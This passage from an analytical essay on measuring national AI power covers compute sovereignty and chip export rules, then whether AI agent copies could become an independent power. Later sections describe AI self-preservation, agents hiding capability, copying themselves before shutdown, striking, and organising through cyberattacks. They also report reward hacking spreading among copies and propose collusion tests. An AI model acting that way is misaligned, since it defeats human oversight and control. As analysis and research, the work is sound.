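A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of use. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

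A hypothetical example shows how such a rule affects an index. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million at home, and Chinese firms rent another 1 million in Malaysia from an American owner. China's share is 10 percent by location and by ownership, but 15 percent by use. If the United States refuses every licence, China's share by use immediately falls to 10 percent. Its shares by location and ownership stay at 10 percent because no chip has moved or changed owner. If American developers then rent the chips in Malaysia, the American share by use rises by five points, and the gap between the two countries widens by ten points in total.

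The right figure depends on the contest. China's share of compute by use would have been the better guide to a commercial race in the summer of 2026, since its developers could train and run models on the rented chips. It would have been misleading for a conflict with the United States even then, because the American government could cut off access to those chips whenever it chose. A measure of latent power that looks ten years ahead should exclude machines that a state can rent only as long as its rival allows it.

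The rule may also affect the quality of Chinese models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst case, because the rule requires licences and the government may grant some of them.

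The forecast is at least consistent with others. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each 64 days behind the closed models on release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, its average lag would be about 155 days. With one release a year, it would be about 246 days, or eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months for Chinese models, and also blames the state of Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, an extra three months of lag would reduce the quality-adjusted value of Moonshot's remaining compute, including its chips at home, by a factor of about 1.6.

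### The sovereignty ratio

Clancy and Naugle would handle this kind of dependence with a ratio that accompanies their measure of national power:

$$\text{AI sovereignty} = \frac{\text{sovereign zettaFLOPS}}{\text{total zettaFLOPS}}$$

One ratio divides the computing power that a state controls by all the computing power it uses, so 1 means that it controls all of it and 0 means that it controls none. A state that relies on computing power it doesn't control could find itself cut off, like one that flies from borrowed aircraft carriers or another country's airfields. A second ratio divides the frontier models that a state controls by all those available to it.

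Suppose a state uses 4 zettaFLOPS. Its own companies supply 1 from data centres at home, a foreign cloud company supplies 1.5 from data centres on its territory, and it rents another 1.5 abroad. If only the domestic companies' hardware is sovereign, the ratio of sovereign to total compute is 1/4, or 0.25. If everything on its territory is sovereign, the ratio is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Clancy and Naugle define sovereignty as independent control, which allows either answer.

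The ratio can also rise as a state gets weaker. If the foreign landlord ends the lease, the state loses more than a third of its computing power, leaving it with 2.5 zettaFLOPS, but its strict ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Reporting the sovereign amount, which stays at 1 zettaFLOPS, next to the total avoids this misleading result. The sovereign amount is what the state could expect to keep in a quarrel with its suppliers, and the total is what it can use while relations are good.

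A stricter reading would leave almost no state with any sovereign compute. Clancy and Naugle argue that a country that buys foreign aircraft and cannot build its own will always rely on a foreign partner. By that standard, the American ratio would be low, because Taiwan makes most of the chips in American data centres. China makes some of its own, but Huawei, its main chip designer, depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get that memory. But relying on foreign suppliers for new chips is a less urgent problem than renting compute from a foreign owner, because chips already in place would keep working for several years after an embargo.

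The maker of an open-weight model can't take it back once a state has downloaded it. A state that runs a foreign open model on its own chips is therefore in a much safer position than one that runs its own model on rented chips. Two separate ratios would not make this difference obvious.

### Whether a government commands the chips on its soil

CINC counts all the steel made in a country, whoever owns the mills, because governments at war have usually been able to direct private industry. The United States did so in the Second World War mainly through contracts and control of scarce materials. In February 1942, for example, it halted the production of civilian cars. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president require companies to put defence orders first.

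The law can limit a state's use of private compute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. An American government could probably buy or demand priority on private chips in an emergency, but it might not be able to take over the companies that own them. China's 2010 mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property, so China may be able to use a larger fraction of its smaller stock of chips.

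Foreign-owned machines are harder for a state to command. A state could seize them in wartime, as the United States seized dozens of Dutch merchant ships in its ports in March 1918. But while a seized ship needs only fuel and a new crew, the owner of a seized data centre could delete the model weights remotely and refuse to supply software updates or spare parts.

The host could still load an open-weight model onto the chips if it had engineers who could run the site. With open models 93 days behind closed ones, a gap equivalent to a factor of 1.58 in compute, a seized chip would be worth a little over 60 percent of the same chip running the best closed model, and less as its parts wore out. Good open models therefore make the location of chips more important, because they give a host state something to run on chips it seizes.

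A government can deny a chip to others more easily than it can use the chip itself. American export rules can restrict a data centre in Malaysia, but they do not let the US government use the computers there. An index of legal command would need to count the chips a state can direct separately from those it can keep from a rival. The United States would lead on both measures, with a larger lead in the chips it can keep from a rival.

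### How far to trust the data

The figures for China are the least reliable. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and information about the country's computing infrastructure is scarce.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for chips smuggled into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the rest of China's stock is about 1.3 million, its total is 1.6 to 2.9 million, or 8 to 14 percent of the world's. The American lead could then be anywhere between about five to one and nine to one. China would be far behind in either case, but the size of the gap affects how much better its models would have to be to compensate.

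Trade records give a partial check on the estimate of smuggled chips. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of such exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. If a server with eight H100s costs about 300,000 dollars, the 3.2 billion dollar difference would buy about 85,000 chips, or an eighth of the median estimate. In that case, either most of the smuggled chips reached China by other routes or the estimate is too high.

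Even the best-documented users' compute is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its electrical capacity and again from its spending on cloud services. The two methods gave similar figures for the end of 2025, 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. The gap is wider for Anthropic. In a memo for its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of its own, while press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

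Estimates of stocks also leave out how much of the hardware is in use, and for what. Clancy and Naugle assume that training hardware is busy 80 percent of the time and inference hardware 40 percent. A state that devotes 70 percent of its chips to training would then keep 68 percent of its stock busy. A state with the same number of chips that devotes 30 percent to training would keep only 52 percent busy, but would run 2.3 times as much inference. The first state would rank higher on an index of chips in use but lower on an index of running copies. A measure of latent power should rank them equally, since either could change the split.

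Public rankings of supercomputers cannot replace these estimates. The best known, the Top500, ranks machines by how fast they solve a standard problem in high-precision arithmetic, which suits weather forecasting and physics better than AI. Operators choose whether to submit their machines, and companies rarely enter the clusters they use to train and run AI models. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) found that a few countries hold most of the capacity on the Top500, and that AI-specific systems are even more concentrated. Japan's Fugaku led the list from 2020 to 2022 without using any GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models. By 2025, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, all long-standing supercomputing powers, had only marginal shares of the world's AI supercomputers.

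## Whether running copies form a power of their own

States and companies use running copies of an AI model much as they use steelworks, and in an index of compute the copies count towards the strength of whoever controls the chips. Karnofsky and Amodei instead imagine the copies as a population that could act for itself. Realist theory can describe such a population only if it resembles a state, which means it must hold resources that others can't easily take away, and its members must act together closely enough to be counted together. China's people count towards Chinese strength because one government can tax and conscript them. A million copies of a model have no such government, so it is unclear which of them to count as one power.

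### Three ways to count ten million copies

Suppose 10 million copies of AI models are running worldwide: 6 million of model X, 3 million of model Y and 1 million of model Z. If every copy pursues its own ends, there are 10 million tiny powers. If all copies of a model act as one, there are three powers, and X outnumbers an alliance of the other two by 6 million to 4 million.

Copies might also side with the agents they work with. Suppose three projects use all 10 million copies. The first has 2 million copies of X and 1.5 million of Y. The second has 2 million of X, 1 million of Y and 300,000 of Z. The third has the remaining 3.2 million. The projects would then be three nearly equal powers, and any two of them would outnumber the third.

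| Unit that acts as one | Number of powers | Share of the largest | Can the others together outnumber it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single copy | 10 million | 0.00001% | Yes |
| All copies of one model | 3 | 60% | No |
| All agents on one project | 3 | 35% | Yes |

The same machines can therefore count as one dominant power or as a balance of powers, depending on what counts as a single actor. Updates complicate this further. If X's developer moves half of its copies to a new version, and only copies with identical weights count as one actor, X becomes two powers with 30 percent each and loses its majority, even though the same number of copies are running on the same chips. Analysts would also find this split harder to see than the breakup of the Soviet Union, which produced visible new governments.

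### The case for treating copies as one actor

The idea that copies of one mind would act together is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software models that behave like a particular person's brain. An operator could save an emulation's state, including its motives and loyalties, test it thoroughly and run as many copies as the hardware allowed. The copies would start with the same values, but those values might diverge as the copies had different experiences. To prevent this, each copy would agree to work for a short time and then be deleted and replaced by a new copy from the same saved state. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies that shared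 its aims.

Shulman expects competition to favour groups of copies. An operator could save a worker when it is most productive and run only copies of that saved state, which might raise output severalfold on short tasks. If competition drove wages down to the cost of renting hardware, even a modest advantage would let one group of copies outbid the others for computers.

A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it routinely deletes and could replace as it built new hardware. Growing back from 10 percent to full strength would take 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks for an economy that doubles every three weeks,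 roughly the pace Shulman has in mind. Two populations of the same size could therefore differ enormously in their willingness to fight, which a count of copies doesn't measure.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) also expects copies of one person to stick together, in groups he calls clans. He thinks clan members would trust one another more than identical twins do. Clans would borrow money, accept legal liability and take part in politics as units, but their members would also belong to teams, firms and cities. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, which would make a clan more like a political faction than a state.

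Other institutions would have reasons to keep clans weak. Hanson points out in the blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* that industrial societies gave up much of the cooperation that strong family clans offered, because they needed people to change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with strangers. He expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for favouritism among copies and to avoid relying on any one clan.

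Hanson also answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that contracts, property rights and trade can already provide most of the gains Shulman expects from shared values. Identical copies may do each job worse than specialists would, but copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge again. Developers of language models can ease this trade-off by training a new version on records of many copies' work and loading it everywhere, although the developer is then the one keeping the copies alike.

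### Same weights, different users

Copies of a language model have more in common than most soldiers in an army do, since they run on the same weights. But different people use them, with different documents and instructions. For example, two law firms on opposite sides of a case can use the same model.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings for 69 employees, with no human involvement once trading began. In some runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies bargained over a broken folding bicycle, each for its own user. The seller's copy asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they agreed on $65. But the experiment gave them little reason to collude, so it doesn't show what they would do if both could gain at their users' expense.

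Agents with different weights can also behave as a group. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five small models in a simulation where every token used energy. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that ran out switched off until another donated some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. With the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others and sometimes switched off themselves as a result. Changing the stated objective thus produced, in five different models, a mild form of the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected from copies of one mind. The stakes were imaginary and the models had only about 4 to 9 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about how capable agents would respond to a real threat of shutdown.

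A shared project or user is a better sign that current agents will act together than a shared model. That could change if training gave copies of a model lasting aims that overrode their instructions.

### How cheating spreads among copies

The largest body of evidence on how agents influence one another is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems with a test that no correct solution could pass, and were told not to write code that just produced the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

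In team experiments, agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
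| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% (32% without) |
| New problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 39% (32% without) |

Cheating also spread when nothing was labelled as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

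Copies can therefore start to behave alike very quickly without anyone ordering them to. If they were attacking their owner instead of taking a shortcut in a programming task, the spread of the behaviour could matter more than the number of agents that started it. But agents that behave alike may not share a goal. Vaid's agents each submitted their own solutions, and the experiments did not test whether they would divide up a plan, accept a loss to help their teammates or resist an opponent.

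Several of the results are evidence against the idea that copies with identical weights share a common will. The same model cheated 4 percent or 94 percent of the time, depending on what was in the file. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Warnings also worked if they came before the system accepted the cheat. In one experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

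The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A population of different models might therefore split by model in some situations, even if its members usually side with their users.

### Agents on other people's chips

Even agents with a firm common purpose would lack a state's resources, because they run on hardware that others own. Suppose one company owns all the chips running model X and replaces it with model Y over a weekend. X falls from 6 million copies to none and Y rises from 3 million to 9 million, but the company is about as strong as before. The number of copies of X was therefore a measure of the company's strength. The agents have no compute of their own if compute belongs to whoever can reassign it at short notice.

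*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) treats the number and quality of agents as advantages for the people and firms that use them. It also describes cloud providers, banks and software platforms as gatekeepers, because agents need access to them to do much of their work. Agents that acquired their own chips would still depend on others for payments, data and network connections.

Workers can strike even if they own no property, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that AI systems might first act together by refusing to work for the companies that use them. An owner could respond by loading another model, so a strike would work only if the substitutes were much worse or joined the strike. The best open model is about three months behind the closed ones, so most owners would have a tolerable substitute for many tasks.

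Realist measures would apply to the agents themselves only if the agents had chips and electricity that no owner or government could cut off. They would also need control of their weights and a supply of replacement hardware, since operators replace chips every three to six years. Their aims would have to last from one task to the next, and they would need a way to make decisions binding on the whole group.

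Goldstein describes how agents might form such a group, using online polls to reach decisions, digital currencies to pool money and cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules. They might later collect taxes to fund police forces for their own protection. Very large AI corporations could become another centre of power. Goldstein doesn't think a government is essential, because loosely coordinated agents could still fight a civil war inside a weak state.

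An analyst could track this process by counting only the copies with secure access to compute. If 60,000 copies of X ran on chips that nobody could reclaim, those 60,000 would count as X's own strength, and the other 5.94 million would stay in the owners' totals. Rented chips would be an intermediate case. A provider can end a lease, but agents that rented equally from ten independent providers would lose only a tenth of their copies if one provider cut them off. They would lose far more if the providers' governments acted together.

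### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

If agents did become a power of their own, a conflict of interest with humans would not have to end in war. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why. Suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, expressed as shares of what is at stake. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share x in the range

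$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Rational states can still fight if they gain by hiding or misrepresenting private information, or if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

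Goldstein applies this to AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can plan against an opponent and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. For systems in between, the mix of visible hardware and hidden model quality could cause both kinds of failure.

**Misjudged strength.** Outsiders can estimate a stock of chips from customs records, buildings and electricity use, which helps both sides agree on how much hardware each has, but outsiders learn much less about the models. Suppose agents have secured as many chips as the government they face, and each side would lose 10 percent of the stakes by fighting. If chances of victory match shares of effective compute, a count of chips gives each side a 50 percent chance. Any settlement that gives the agents between 40 and 60 percent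 of the stakes is then better for both sides than war.

Now suppose that the agents secretly have a model that achieves three times as much per chip. They expect a 75 percent chance of winning and will accept no less than 65 percent of the stakes. The government still expects an even fight and wants at least 40 percent. Together they demand 105 percent, so no deal satisfies both. If the government knew about the model, any agreement giving the agents between 65 and 85 percent would be better for both sides than war. A hidden 2.3-fold advantage is enough to eliminate the bargaining range. If efficiency grows sixfold per year, a lead of less than six months provides that advantage.

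The agents could announce their advantage, but the government might think they were bluffing. If they launched a demonstration attack to prove it, they would reveal flaws that the government could fix, which could destroy the advantage. Fearon describes the same problem before the Russo-Japanese War. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its army's reforms, but it couldn't convince Russia of its strength without giving away its plans.

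People can fail to notice a difference in model quality even after it has cost them money. In two runs of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly gave participants either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

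Goldstein adds that existing benchmarks don't translate into chances of victory, that no earlier war of this kind could serve as a guide, and that humans may refuse to believe an AI could beat them. A government that was certain of victory but expected losses equal to 10 percent of the stakes would demand at least 90 percent of the stakes in a settlement. Agents expecting the same losses would accept that only if they put their own chances at 20 percent or less. But the agents might know little more about their chances than the government did, and both sides could then arrive at similar odds.

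A side that expects to become weaker may fight while it still has the advantage, because it can't trust its rival to keep promises once the rival is stronger. Goldstein considers two rounds of bargaining in which the winner of a war in the first round also takes the second. Suppose each round is worth 1, and a government has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but a new model will cut this to 20 percent before the second round. If the losses from war are worth 0.1, fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the government. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first round, even if the agents concede everything, and can count on only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the second. Because this adds up to at most 1.1, the government does better by fighting now.

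Both sides would do better with a permanent division of 70 to 30, which would be worth 1.4 to the government and 0.6 to the agents, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But the agents would want to renegotiate once they had the new model, and the government knows this. If the model cut the government's chances only to 50 percent, a large enough concession in the first round could still keep the peace. Below 40 percent, no concession would be large enough. On the same assumption about effective compute, the government's chances would fall to 40 percent if the model multiplied what the agents got from their chips by 3.5.

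Building enough data centres to gain that much would take years and attract attention, giving the other side time to respond or to negotiate in small steps. An operator can load a new model onto existing chips within hours, without any change visible to outsiders. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can cope with gradual shifts in power, so sudden ones are probably more dangerous. A promise to limit chip numbers is also easier to check than a promise not to use a better model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

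Some concessions would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch, which would make the agents weaker, and a right to improve themselves, which would make them stronger. Secure compute is another such concession. Agents would need it to become a power at all, so an owner who granted it to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

An off-switch could also give an advantage to whoever acted first. Suppose the agents would win half the time if they copied themselves to safety before their owner reacted, but only 10 percent of the time if the owner cut the power first. That 40-point difference is larger than the 20 points the two sides together would lose by fighting, so at least one side would always gain by attacking, whatever they had agreed. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large in wars between states, and thinks they more commonly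 narrow the range of possible deals.

Copies might also help solve these problems. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from each side, working inside a program that everyone can examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and resetting them to an earlier state would stop them from carrying secrets home. Hanson describes a sealed system in which two temporary copies look at private evidence and only a yes or no comes out. With something similar, Japan might have proved its strength without revealing its plans. But each side would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the program or with its own inspectors, and a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

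### Testing an index on competing agents

No known experiment has tested whether shares of compute predict which group of agents wins a contest. Project Deal varied the quality of the models. The Energy Society deducted more energy per token from larger models, but every variant gave the agents equal starting reserves. Its larger models used more energy than they earned, even when the rate per token was the same for all models.

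Two other experiments come close to testing this. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) ranks agents that must spend credits on each decision in a programming contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68.4 percent of the time, more than twice as often as its closest competitor, but the contest compares how well models manage a budget. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others over a shared resource. Across 11 models, the resource ran out sooner when the dominant agent took more (a correlation of −0.86). But that agent's power came from the simulation's rules, and it had no advantage in compute.

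A direct test would have two teams attack and defend computer networks, with compute in ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. Researchers would vary model quality separately and record each index's forecast before each contest. They could then compare the forecasts based on raw compute, the number of copies and quality-adjusted compute with those from a rule that always picks the newer model. The scoring should penalise misplaced confidence, as Carroll and Kenkel's does, and count draws as outcomes.

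Such a test would need about 375 contests, far more than Beckley's 54 wars, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a measure that predicts the winner 67 percent of the time from one that does so 60 percent of the time. If each side's run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, the total would be about $126,000. The contests with more unequal budgets would cost more.

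The teams should also be able to settle before playing, and fighting should carry a penalty. In half of the contests, researchers would tell both teams which models they faced. In the other half, they would tell each team only how much compute its opponent had. If teams misjudge strength because they can't see the quality of the opposing models, they should settle less often when they know only the amount of compute.

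A further version could test whether to count copies of a model as one group or as part of each user's strength. Researchers would put copies of the same model on opposing teams and let them earn a larger reward by secretly cooperating against their instructions, then repeat the contest with different models on each side. If copies of the same model colluded much more often than different models did, analysts would have reason to add them together across users. If the copies followed their instructions instead, analysts would count them toward whoever gave those instructions.
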